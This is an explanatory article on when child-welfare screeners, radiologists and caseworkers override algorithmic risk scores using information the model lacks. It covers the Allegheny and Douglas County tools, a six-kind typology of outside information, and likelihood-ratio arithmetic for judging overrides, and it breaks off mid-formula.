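# When frontline workers override an algorithm using information it does not have

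## What an override is and what a model leaves out

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and shops often give their frontline staff a score or a suggested action from a statistical model but leave the final decision to them. The recommendation is the action that the model, or a rule applied to its score, suggests for a case. An override is a worker's final decision that differs from the recommendation. Some overrides come from habit or distrust, while others happen because the worker has learned something about the case that nobody entered into the model. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review studies of pricing and stock ordering in which overrides lowered performance overall, and others in which human discretion helped because people had information that the algorithm ignored.

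An invented call to the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates the terms. It follows the procedure that Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed at the county's office for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). A teacher reports that an eight-year-old boy has come to school hungry and unwashed for two weeks. The call screener, the worker who answers, takes down the names of the boy and the adults in his home, looks up the county's records on them, and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that estimates the risk to the child. The score is 19 out of 20, high enough to carry a recommendation to screen the report in, which means sending it on for investigation. But the screener has also asked the teacher what changed two weeks ago. The teacher says the boy's mother went into hospital for surgery, and his grandmother moved in yesterday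 to look after him. The screener proposes to screen the report out, which means closing it without an investigation, and a supervisor reads the file and agrees.

The county's records on the family are the model inputs, the recorded facts the model uses to compute its score. The surgery and the grandmother's arrival are outside information, meaning anything the worker knows about a case that is not in the model inputs. Economists call this private information, and some computer scientists call it unobservables. The supervisor's decision to close the report is the override. It is a corrective override if the recommendation was wrong, for instance because the boy was already safe and an investigator would have found nothing to act on.

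Nobody may ever learn whether the override was right, because the county did not investigate this family and so there are no findings to check. Outcomes that are visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions are called selective outcomes, and they make overrides hard to judge. Researchers often resort to a comparison with the algorithm alone, which is the calculated result of following every recommendation. They use the same comparison to study a disparity, which is a difference between groups in how often workers make a decision, before accounting for differences in risk. The best-known case is the racial gaps in Allegheny. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan point out in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the algorithm alone is a purely theoretical policy for the Allegheny tool, because its designers did not mean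 it to run without human supervision.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Before August 2016, the county's screeners relied on professional judgment. The county expected them to search its Data Warehouse, a database that links child welfare histories with arrest records and other files. But Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners had little guidance on how to use what they found, and that the county could not confirm whether they had looked. Screeners also did not learn what later happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve. The county's own analysis of that period, published on the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, found that workers had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

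The tool affects only calls where the county can choose whether to investigate. Pennsylvania sorts reports into two legal categories. Reports that allege abuse as state law defines it are investigated automatically, whatever the score. The county has a choice about the rest, which mostly allege neglect and make up the large majority.

The first version of the tool, which the county deployed in August 2016, consisted of two models. One estimated how likely a child was to be placed outside the home after an investigation, and the other how likely someone was to report the same child again. The developers trained both on the county's referral records from April 2010 to July 2014. The inputs covered demographics, past child welfare contact, public benefits, adult and juvenile criminal justice involvement, and behavioural health for every person on the report. The tool converted each probability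 into a score from 1 to 20, with a twentieth of the cases at each score. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the screener saw one number, the highest score across both models and all the children on the report. If the highest re-referral score was 15 and the highest placement score was 17, the screen displayed 17.

That first version also attached a mandatory flag to reports with the highest placement risk, those in which at least one child had a placement score of 18 or more. A screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. The flag depended on the placement score, not the displayed number, so a report with a re-referral score of 19 and a placement score of 12 would have displayed a 19 without a flag.

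Later versions dropped the re-referral model and predicted removal from the home alone. Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the reason in its April 2024 paper *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*: a high re-referral score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse or neglect. The same paper describes the rules then in force:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" and no number, and the software sets the decision to screen in by default.
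- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the default is to screen out.
- In all other cases the screener sees the number, with no default.

Under these rules, the screener who took the teacher's call would have seen a label instead of a score of 19. In cases with no default, it is unclear what counts as an override, because a score of 15 is not a recommendation. A worker can override a score only in relation to some threshold, and if the agency has not set one, a researcher who counts overrides has to choose it. Two studies of the same tool can then report different override rates even if they agree on what workers decided in every case.

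In practice, the "mandatory" screen-in rule adds a step to closing a high-scoring report but does not forbid closing it. The county's web page states that the allegations in a call with a score at the highest levels "must be investigated", but the April 2024 paper describes the high-risk protocol as a default that intake supervisors can override and regularly do. The paper cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that supervisors were already overriding about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins. Kawakami and colleagues, who watched workers use a later version, also describe an override process that a supervisor had to complete before closing a report with a score of 18 or more.

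According to the April 2024 paper, investigators and caseworkers never see the score used at the hotline, so it cannot directly influence their findings or a later decision to remove a child.

### What the screener has and the model lacks

Screeners in Allegheny hear the call and can also read the county records behind the model's inputs. Time limits how much of this material they can use, since the records run to hundreds of data elements and the department counts more than 80 screening decisions a day. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the county introduced the tool partly to identify high-risk cases when the caller's information is insufficient or inconclusive. The model is meant to combine many old facts consistently, while the screener also has new facts from the call.

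*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar child protection tool in another county, explains that the developers could not use the text of incoming reports to build the model because it never reached the state's servers. The workers heard the full narrative of the call read aloud in a team meeting before anyone consulted the score. They could also look up nearly all of the information the algorithm used, which the score summarized in one number.

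Outside information can be a caller's story, but it can also be a correct record when the model has received a wrong one. This happened in Allegheny, where a technical glitch corrupted some inputs to the first version of the model. If a screener could see a family's earlier reports on file but the model's input listed zero, the screener had information that the score did not reflect.

### Meehl's broken leg

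The standard example of outside information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions by experts with predictions by formula. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain man will make his weekly visit to the cinema. Even if the formula is very good, an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore it and predict that he will stay at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have mattered in the data behind it.

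Meehl warned that people see exceptions like the broken leg too often, and he did not offer the example as a general licence to overrule formulas. A real broken leg is easy to verify, and in Meehl's day a man in a hip cast was almost certain to miss the film. Most of what an observer notices is weaker evidence, though it may feel just as telling.

An observer who overrides the formula too often can do worse than the formula alone, even if some of the overrides are right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the formula predicts a visit every week and is right in 90 weeks out of 100. An observer who overrides it only in the two weeks when the man's leg is broken raises the total to 92. Now suppose the observer also overrides it in ten other weeks, because the man looked tired or it was raining, and he goes anyway in eight of them. Those ten overrides spoil eight correct predictions and fix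 two wrong ones, so the total falls to 86.

A broken leg and rain differ in their likelihood ratios. In child protection, this ratio is how much more often a piece of information appears in cases that end badly than in cases that do not. In the cinema example, it compares the weeks when the man stays at home with the weeks when he goes. Broken legs occur occasionally in the weeks he stays at home and almost never in the weeks he goes, so the ratio is very large. Rain is nearly as common in both, so it should hardly change the prediction. The grandmother's arrival in the hotline call probably falls somewhere in between. It bears directly on who is feeding the boy, but the teacher may have the story wrong, the grandmother may leave next week, and a score of 19 reflects a family history that her arrival does not change.

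### Three reasons for disagreeing with a recommendation

A worker can reject a recommendation without having any information the tool lacks. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, and they list knowledge of context beyond the model as one of several influences on how far workers relied on the Allegheny tool. They separately discuss a mismatch between what the tool predicts and what workers are trying to decide, and report that workers compared the tool's abilities with their own. Separating these three reasons helps in judging overrides.

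**Outside information.** The supervisor closes the boy's file because of what the teacher said about the surgery and the grandmother. The model might have produced a different score if its inputs had included those facts.

**A different weighing of the same inputs.** Suppose instead that the supervisor had noticed the father's nine-year-old drug conviction in the county records and decided it was too old to count for much. The model already uses the father's criminal record, and its developers derived the weights from nearly 77,000 past referrals. The supervisor is replacing one of those weights with a personal estimate. The supervisor could be right, but the odds are poor. Fogliato and colleagues cite decades of research, starting with Meehl's, in which statistical models outperformed human experts at prediction.

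**A different goal or threshold.** In the tool's first version, a family could score 19 because someone was likely to phone the hotline again. A supervisor who cared only about serious harm could accept that forecast and still close the report. Two supervisors might also agree on a child's chance of removal but disagree about whether it justifies the intrusion of an investigation. Goals can also differ in shops. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), as summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, found that store managers could add value to an automatic ordering system by accounting for in-store handling costs, which the system did not include.

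These reasons call for different remedies. An agency can test a dispute about weights on past cases, because the worker and the model use the same records, and correct the model if the workers are right. A dispute about goals is a matter of policy. The people in charge should settle it once for every family, as Allegheny County did when it removed the re-referral model, since otherwise the outcome depends on which supervisor is on duty. Outside information is harder to deal with in advance, because it arrives with the individual case, often in a conversation, and reweighting the existing inputs cannot recover it. It is therefore the strongest reason to leave the final decision with a worker, though that still leaves open how often workers who rely on it are right.

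In practice, the reasons mix. A supervisor who mentions the grandmother may also think the score gives old convictions too much weight, and a log of only the score and the decision won't show which reasons were involved.

### The power to override in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can decide not to use them in a particular situation, and can disregard, override or reverse their output. Under the 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The article contains no test for when a worker's information is good enough to justify an override.

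## Finding out what workers know that the model does not

An agency can identify what its workers know that the model does not more reliably by comparing the model's documented inputs with the reasons workers give while deciding real cases than by asking them what the model leaves out, because many workers do not know what goes into it. When Kawakami and colleagues visited the Allegheny hotline, the county had been using its screening tool for about half a decade, but most screeners and supervisors still knew very little about the data behind the score.

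### Making the inventory

The data dictionary is the first document to check, since it gives the name, possible values and meaning of every input. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which tests language models on building risk predictors, includes a short one for a child welfare hotline. Its inputs are the child's age, the number of earlier referrals and removals, whether the call alleges neglect or physical abuse, and a caregiver risk score from 0 to 10. Even this short list can settle a disagreement about what the model ignores, because it shows that the model receives information about the family's history but not about who made the call.

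Deployed models can have much longer lists of inputs. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool in Douglas County, Colorado, whose model had 460 predictors. The lists also change. In Allegheny, the developers added broad categories of allegation in 2018 and dropped public welfare records in November of that year. A supervisor whom Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed still named public assistance among the things that drove the score. The inventory should therefore include its date and the model version.

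The next step is to sit with workers on live cases. Kawakami and colleagues shadowed screeners as an apprentice would, asking them to think aloud and saving questions until after calls. This is slow work. Only seven of the 32 calls they observed led to a recommendation made with the tool. The two supervisors they observed made 14 screening decisions with it in an hour and a half. Watching supervisors yields more decisions per hour, but supervisors work largely from the screener's report, so an observer who watches only them will miss whatever the screener heard and did not write down.

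Observing workers also reveals things they do not report about themselves. One screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched a report from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a score that was high, but not high enough to trigger the mandatory rule.

Written override reasons can be an incomplete source, though they seem easier to collect. Allegheny required workers to explain in a text box why they were closing a report with a top score, but workers found the box tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some said the replies merely defended the score, and they stopped sending feedback. The log also omits disagreements that never became overrides. Some workers admitted to following a high score against their own judgment because an analytics team reviewed how often the office overrode the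 mandatory screen-ins. An observer should also ask about cases in which the worker went along with the score.

For each case, the observer writes down the reason in the worker's own words, where the fact came from, and whether the worker mentioned it before or after seeing the score. For the invented call about the eight-year-old boy, the observer might write "grandmother moved in yesterday" and note that the fact came from the teacher and that the worker mentioned it before seeing the score. The observer then checks the data dictionary and marks whether the model's inputs include the reason.

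The observer has to do this marking, because workers are often wrong about what the model uses. One Allegheny screener said that allegations did not affect the score, then reran the tool on a case with new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse and saw the score rise. Others believed that every additional person on a report raised the score. That fits the weights on parents and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children has a negative weight. Some reasons need to be split, because the category "neglect" is an input to the Allegheny model but the details of what the caller saw are not.

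If a worker blames one relative's record for a high score, an analyst can rerun the model on a test copy of the case without that relative and compare the scores. Some Allegheny workers were already doing this informally.

### Six kinds of outside information

The reasons workers gave in Allegheny and Douglas County fall into six kinds. Separating them is useful because an agency can eliminate some by improving its data, while others will still depend on information only the worker has.

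Some facts, including callers' motives and tone, are never recorded. Kawakami and colleagues describe a low-scoring report that workers screened in because the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no data on that relative. Douglas County caseworkers trusted statements from police officers and healthcare workers but were wary of adults going through a divorce. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that people usually contribute an interpretation to a shared task rather than the raw signal they perceived. A screener who reports that a caller "sounded vindictive" has already drawn a conclusion, so the observer should ask what the caller said.

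Other facts are recorded, but the model does not use them. The Douglas County caseworkers could look up parents' court records, while the model used only child welfare and public benefits data. Case notes are a larger source of unused facts. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a risk assessment tool that more than 30 US states have adopted, with the notes of caseworkers who used it. The scores did not match what the caseworkers had written about risk in the same families. This is evidence that the notes contain different information, but not that they are more accurate than the scores.

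A fact can also be too recent for the model to have. In one Douglas County case, the report suggested that a divorce had set off the parents' drinking and drug problems. A caseworker guessed that the score was low because the only history was a single drink-driving charge, and said the tool could not "catch" the new trouble. The caseworker was right that the tool could not catch it, since the model did not use the current report. But the model did not use parents' criminal records either, so the charge was also outside information.

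Sometimes the input is accurate but context changes what it means. Past referrals raise the Allegheny score, and screeners told Kawakami and colleagues about "retaliation reports", in which parents fighting over custody repeatedly report each other. The referral count is correct, but a screener who knows about the feud will read it partly as a measure of the parents' hostility. The child may still be in danger, because a parent with a grudge can be telling the truth. In a Douglas County case, caseworkers thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. According to the report, the child was living temporarily with a new step-parent.

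A worker who seems to be using extra context may only be weighing the same inputs differently. An Allegheny screener discounted a parent's criminal history because the record had been clean for ten years and other signs suggested the parent had "started a new life". The ten clean years were already in the records, so only the other signs could count as outside information.

The fifth kind is a plan that will change the outcome. Douglas County caseworkers justified four screen-outs by noting that the family already had a social worker or that someone had already referred a parent to a substance abuse counsellor. Counselling could lower the family's risk, even though its history may look just as bad. But the model's training data already include families who got help, so the plan adds most when this family is getting something that similar families usually did not. In the hotline example in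 *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, families whose cases the agency opened received services for six months, and the dataset counts new referrals over the same six months, so the outcomes it records can reflect that help.

Procedure was also a factor in these four screen-outs. State rules allowed caseworkers to address a new concern within an assessment that was already open, so a team might see no reason to open another, however high the risk.

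The last kind is an error in the inputs. One Allegheny screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father whom the tool had wrongly included. The screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Workers saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. Input errors are the easiest kind to confirm, because someone can correct the record and run the model again. Even after an override, someone should still correct the record, because the same mistake may otherwise inflate the score the next time someone calls about the child.

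A fact may fit more than one kind. The visiting relative, for example, was both unrecorded and recent. Asking whether faster updates would have brought the fact into the model helps to classify it. If they would have, the fact was too recent. Faster updates will not help if the database has no field for the fact, and it then counts as never recorded.

### The Douglas County transcripts

Most studies of overrides have data only on the score and the final decision. Eiermann and colleagues could also study the discussions that led to the decisions, because the county agreed to videotape the meetings where teams of caseworkers decide whether to investigate a report. The meetings were part of a randomised trial in which only some teams had access to the score. The county taped 52 meetings and properly saved 41 of the recordings. The transcripts cover 207 reports, some of which went to teams with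 the score.

Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and nearly three on a first discussion. The county told teams with access to the score to open it after that discussion and consider it in their final decision. The tool rated the child's predicted risk of removal from the home within two years from 1 to 20, and showed the predicted removal rate at each score. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

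Caseworkers talked about the score but never the removal rates. They paid attention mainly to very high and very low scores. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another dismissed mid-range scores as useless. Screeners in Allegheny had similar trouble with scores between about 10 and 14. A team that ignores a middling score has no reason to argue with it, so an inventory built only from objections to scores will mostly cover the extremes. The observer will have to ask workers directly what they knew about the cases in the middle.

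When the score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually kept the decision and explained the difference by criticising the tool. Eiermann and colleagues sort these criticisms into three groups: that the model relied too much on history, that it gave too much weight to particular risk factors such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. An inventory of what workers know that the model does not would instead sort them by whether they contain outside information. A complaint about history does if the caseworker can point to a recent event, such as a divorce or a parent who has stopped taking medication; otherwise it is an argument about weights. The same test applies to complaints about alcohol. In one case the caseworkers thought a score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol", but the report also mentioned that the parents had been sober for two weeks. The sobriety was new information,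 but the belief that the model overweights drinking was a guess about its coefficients, which the caseworkers had not been trained to check.

The researchers found only two decisions that a high score changed. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pressed colleagues to reconsider, because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said they were no longer comfortable with the decision. To check that the help already under way covered the new allegation, the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed merging the two into one investigation.

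The two changes do not give a rate of two in 207, because only some of the teams had a score to respond to. A team could also keep its decision without rejecting the score, since the county did not tie any action to a particular score.

The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. The county has since updated the model.

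### Testing a claim of context

Eiermann and colleagues read many of the caseworkers' explanations as rationalisations. In their account, a team had reached a decision, saw a score that conflicted with it, and then speculated about the tool's faults instead of looking at the case again. The transcripts give this reading some support. Caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own view, although the model lacked the current report in those cases too. They also speculated freely about the model while knowing little about its inputs.

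However, the county's procedure makes this interpretation hard to confirm. Teams discussed each report before they opened the score, so any objection to the score had to come after a first judgment, whether or not it had merit. A team with solid outside information would also have kept its decision.

The researchers' statistical test has the same problem. They used a logistic regression to see whether decisions followed the scores and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.04). They take this to confirm that the scores rarely made anyone reconsider. But the coefficient might also be near zero if teams based their decisions on the new report, which the model did not use. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point of score, so a sizeable association over ten points is possible in either direction.

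An observer can do better by checking individual claims, even without knowing how the case turned out. One check is whether the fact came up before workers saw the score. A Douglas County team screened out a report of neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the report did not describe a malnourished child, and that the boy had soap to wash with and had made it home from school. The caseworker argued this after seeing the score, but the details came from the report, which the team had already read. Agencies can make this check routine by having workers write down their decision and the main fact behind it before they open the score. Workers in both counties already liked to guess the score before looking at it, so pausing at that point would be familiar to them.

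Another check is to compare workers' reasons with the data dictionary. A different Douglas County team defended a screen-out against a score of 19, arguing that the family's earlier reports and the concerns about substance use were "from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. The model used the family's history of child welfare contact, so that part of the argument gives the history less weight but adds no information that the model lacked.

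It also helps to ask "what does the model not have here?" when the score and the worker agree, because this can reveal whether workers use the missing information selectively. Suppose a screener dismisses a high score by citing a custody feud, then investigates another feuding family with an equally high score without mentioning the feud. Unless the two families differ in some other relevant way, the feud was probably not the reason for the first decision.

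The observer can also ask what the worker would have done if the fact had been different. A team that closes a report because the mother is seeing a counsellor should be more likely to investigate a similar mother who is not. The observer can test this with past files if they record who was in treatment. If the team closed both kinds of report equally often, the counselling did not affect its decisions, even though the team gave it as a reason.

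Vague claims are the hardest to check. "The model doesn't have the whole story" is true of every case, so it doesn't explain why this one should be treated differently. The observer should keep asking until the worker names a fact that someone else could look up or that might not be true of another family.

### Radiologists and job-centre caseworkers

A radiologist and an AI tool may look at the same image, so the radiologist is less likely to have information the tool lacks. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing at a large US teaching hospital. They studied 40 radiologists in three departments, which used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess the bone age of children who were growing slowly. In each department, the radiologists formed their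 own view before opening the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw.

The cancer specialists used information beyond the current scan. One judged a three-millimetre lung nodule to be benign after finding it was the same size on a scan from five years earlier. Another recommended a biopsy for a breast abnormality that did not look especially suspicious, because a genetic test had just shown that the patient was at increased risk. A hospital making an inventory would have to confirm in the vendor's documentation that the tool did not receive the old scan or the genetic test before counting them as outside information.

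By contrast, radiologists assessing bone age had almost no information beyond the x-ray that the tool also analysed, only a different way of weighing what it showed. They noted the child's age and sex, then compared the single x-ray of the hand and wrist with standard images in a textbook. When the tool's result differed from theirs, they wondered whether it gave more weight to the wrist, while they relied mostly on the fingers.

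When lung specialists disagreed with the tool, they went back to the spot it had marked, changed the contrast, compared earlier scans and regularly revised their opinion. Breast specialists, who had less than three minutes per case on average, mostly dismissed marks on tissue they had already judged normal.

A quick dismissal can still be based on fact. One breast specialist dismissed the breast tool's mark because the same mass had been visible on imaging from a couple of years before, which a colleague could have verified in seconds. Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether ignoring the tool helped or harmed patients, because they lacked full information about the patients' later health.

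Research on job centres shows that workers can have many objections to a model but little information that it lacks. Holten Møller and colleagues (2020) held design workshops with job-placement caseworkers, data scientists and system developers. According to Kawakami and colleagues' summary, the data scientists were set on predicting who was at risk of long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support. Adding inputs to the model would not have resolved the caseworkers' objection, because they objected to its purpose. An inventory of what workers know should list such objections separately.

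### Language models that read case notes

Language models can turn written notes into inputs for an algorithm, which would give it some of the facts it lacks. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tried this with a large Canadian child welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. The agency worried that its caseworkers stayed involved with some families longer than necessary. Each family had a service plan with goals, such as a family member learning to control his anger. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a language model they could run locally to protect the data, to pick out the case notes with information about those goals. They labelled the same notes by hand to check its performance. They also used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by theme.

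The tools could help signal progress towards the goals and departures from them. They failed to detect how a case was developing when doing so required discretionary judgment based on social work training, which was where practitioners most wanted support.

*The Accuracy Trap* (2026) applies the method to the same sort of documents and describes their contents. Caseworkers' notes cover their dealings with the family, their observations and their correspondence with others involved in the case, such as doctors and lawyers. Notes like these could contain much of what the Allegheny and Douglas County models lacked. Neither study sorted its results by kind of outside information, but the contents of the notes suggest what a model would gain from them.

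| Kind of outside information | What a model gains from reading notes | What remains with the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Nothing, unless someone writes it down | The caller's manner, and doubts that the worker kept out of the file |
| Recorded but not used | Much of it | Records in systems the model cannot reach |
| Too recent | Events in notes that workers have already filed | Today's call and anything since the last entry |
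| Context that changes what an input means | Explanations in the file, such as a custody dispute | Explanations that nobody wrote down or connected to the input |
| A plan that will change the outcome | Goals and activities in the service plan | A sense of whether the family will follow through |
| Errors in the inputs | Contradictions between the notes and the database | Knowing which of the two is right, and spotting errors that workers copied into the notes |

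A hotline would gain less from case notes than an agency that already works with the family. The Canadian notes were about families receiving ongoing services, and caseworkers had spent the first month getting to know them before drawing up the plan. A family reported for the first time may have no notes. Transcripts of the calls would give the model some of the missing information, but not what the screener failed to ask or what the caller held back.

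A model also may not use a fact well even when it is in the text. Moon and colleagues cite earlier work by Moon and others that found limitations in using case notes to predict outcomes. The Douglas County model did not use the descriptions in reports, and Eiermann and colleagues leave to future research the question of how workers will respond to tools that analyse them.

An agency that adds notes or calls to its model has to redo the inventory, because workers may keep correcting for facts that the model now includes. For example, a screener might record a custody feud in the notes, get a lower score because of it, and then count the feud again when deciding to close the report.

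## Deciding whether outside information justifies an override

Relevant information that the model lacks justifies an override only if it is strong enough to move the estimated risk across the action threshold, the level of risk at which the agency wants its workers to act. To check this, the worker turns the model's probability into odds, multiplies them by the information's likelihood ratio among cases with the same score, and converts the result back to a probability to compare with the threshold.

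### The odds rule

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% therefore means odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

In an invented example, a model estimates a 10% risk that a six-year-old girl reported to a hotline will come to serious harm without an investigation. The agency investigates at 20% or above, so the recommendation is to screen the report out. The caller, a teacher, mentions that the girl's mother was drunk when she came to collect her daughter. Among families with the same score, this happens in 30% of cases where the child would come to serious harm without an investigation and 10% of other cases, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A 10% risk is odds of 1/9, and multiplying by 3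 gives odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%. This is above the threshold, so the screener should override the recommendation and screen the report in.

Counting families gives the same answer. Of 1,000 families with this score, 100 are harmful cases and 900 are harmless. The mother arrives drunk in 30 of the harmful cases and 90 of the harmless ones. That makes 120 families, and 30 of them, or 25%, are harmful cases.

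An override can also be justified without being corrective. The child would have been safe in 90 of the 120 families, so three out of four of these overrides would lead to a needless investigation. The agency accepts this by setting the threshold at 20%. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the threshold, which is that a decision-maker should act when the odds exceed the ratio of how bad a false alarm is to how bad a miss is. A threshold of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so this agency treats a missed case of harm as four times as bad as a needless investigation.

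Workers will rarely know a likelihood ratio precisely, but they can ask whether it is plausibly large enough. The ratio they need depends on how far the model's estimate lies from the threshold:

| Model's risk | Recommendation at a 20% threshold | Likelihood ratio needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Screen out | At least 12.25 |
| 5% | Screen out | At least 4.75 |
| 10% | Screen out | At least 2.25 |
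| 15% | Screen out | At least 1.42 |
| 30% | Screen in | Below 0.58 |
| 60% | Screen in | Below 0.17 |

A reassuring fact, one that is more common in harmless cases, has a ratio below 1. To justify closing a report at 60%, the fact has to be more than six times as common in harmless cases as in harmful ones. News that a relative has just moved in to help might not meet that standard, but it could easily be enough to close a report at 25%.

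The absence of a warning sign is also evidence, and a screener who counts only the bad answers will tend to override too often. If the screener had asked the teacher about the mother and heard that the mother was sober, the ratio would be 70% divided by 90%, or 0.78, and the risk would fall to about 8%.

The screener can combine the model's output with a likelihood ratio only if that output is a probability. A score of 19 out of 20 is a rank, so the screener would first need to know how often families with that score come to harm. The likelihood ratio and the probability must also refer to the same outcome, which here is serious harm and not another call to the hotline.

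### Counting the same evidence twice

The phrase "among cases with the same score" matters because the model's inputs may already reflect part of what the worker has noticed. Suppose the inputs include records of treatment for alcohol problems. Parents who turn up drunk at school are more likely to have such records, so many of the harmful cases with a drunk parent already have higher scores than this family. The sign might appear in 30% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones across all families, but in only 15% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones among families with a 10% risk score. The ratio of 1.5 then raises this family's risk from 10% to 14%, which does not change the recommendation.

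A screener who uses 3 here counts the mother's drinking twice, once through the score and once through the teacher's account. The account is new information, since no record covers what happened at the school gate, but the 10% already reflects much of what it implies about the child's risk.

The screener's own facts can also overlap with each other. Suppose a neighbour also calls about the mother's drinking. If she has seen it herself, a second ratio of 3 would raise the risk from 25% to 50%, but if she is repeating what the teacher told her, the risk stays at 25%.

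Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, mathematically model this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, a person and an AI system each draw on part of a common pool of evidence, but the person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of what the person already knows. In one example, a physician adjusts a recommendation for a key test result that it already incorporates.

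They treat the benefit of AI assistance as the value the AI's information would add to the person's own if the person used it perfectly, minus a penalty for the mistakes the person makes in combining the two sources. Assistance makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the added value.

Whether seeing an AI's output improves a person's decisions depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, the person gains even if they ignore it and count the shared information twice. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. If the overlap is large, a person assisted by AI is never the best decision-maker, because the person does better alone while the AI is weak and the AI does better alone once it is strong. When the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the overlap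 stays roughly the same as the AI improves, so a more accurate model does not by itself stop double counting.

These results describe an idealised person who always ignores the overlap, and a hotline would have to measure its own results. As a quick first check before using a fact, the screener can look in the data dictionary for inputs that tend to accompany it, such as treatment records in the case of drinking, and assume a smaller ratio if there are any.

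### Observations that may be mistaken

The screener did not see the mother and has to judge from the teacher's description whether she was drunk or only exhausted or ill. Suppose this information does not overlap with the algorithm's inputs, so the ratio for actual drunkenness is 3. Suppose also that screeners judge correctly only 80% of the time, whether the parent was drunk or sober.

In the 100 harmful cases, screeners would recognise 24 of the 30 drunk mothers and wrongly suspect 14 of the 70 sober ones, a total of 38. In the 900 harmless cases, they would recognise 72 of the 90 drunk mothers and wrongly suspect 162 of the 810 sober ones, a total of 234. Screeners would therefore judge the mother drunk in 38% of harmful cases and 26% of harmless ones. The first rate is about 1.46 times the second, which raises the risk to 14%, so the recommendation stands here too.

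Because sober mothers far outnumber drunk ones, screeners who are right 80% of the time would wrongly judge many more mothers to be drunk than they would correctly identify. To justify the override, they would need to be right about 95% of the time. If the observation also overlaps with the algorithm's inputs, so that its ratio would be 1.5 without mistakes, 80% accuracy lowers the ratio to about 1.12, and the risk rises only to 11%.

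The screener can improve the odds of being right by asking another question, such as whether the teacher smelled alcohol or had spoken to the mother at all. The answer may help settle the case more than a long discussion of what drunkenness implies.

### When workers do not know how good the model is

The calculation assumes that the model's 10% estimate is accurate. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the risk to only 14% if 5% of families with that estimate actually come to harm, but to 35% if 15% do. A worker who does not know how accurate the model is cannot tell which of these applies.

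Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who knows how accurate their own judgment is and how it relates to the AI's predictions, but not how accurate those predictions are. They look for a way of using the AI that never does worse on average than ignoring it, and sometimes does better, across all the levels of AI accuracy the person considers possible.

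Someone who knew the AI's quality could benefit from any useful information in its predictions that their own judgment did not already contain. Without that knowledge, the guarantee depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If the AI is at least slightly informative and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's, a safe way of using it exists. If their errors do tend to coincide, it exists only when:

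γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's judgment that is noise)

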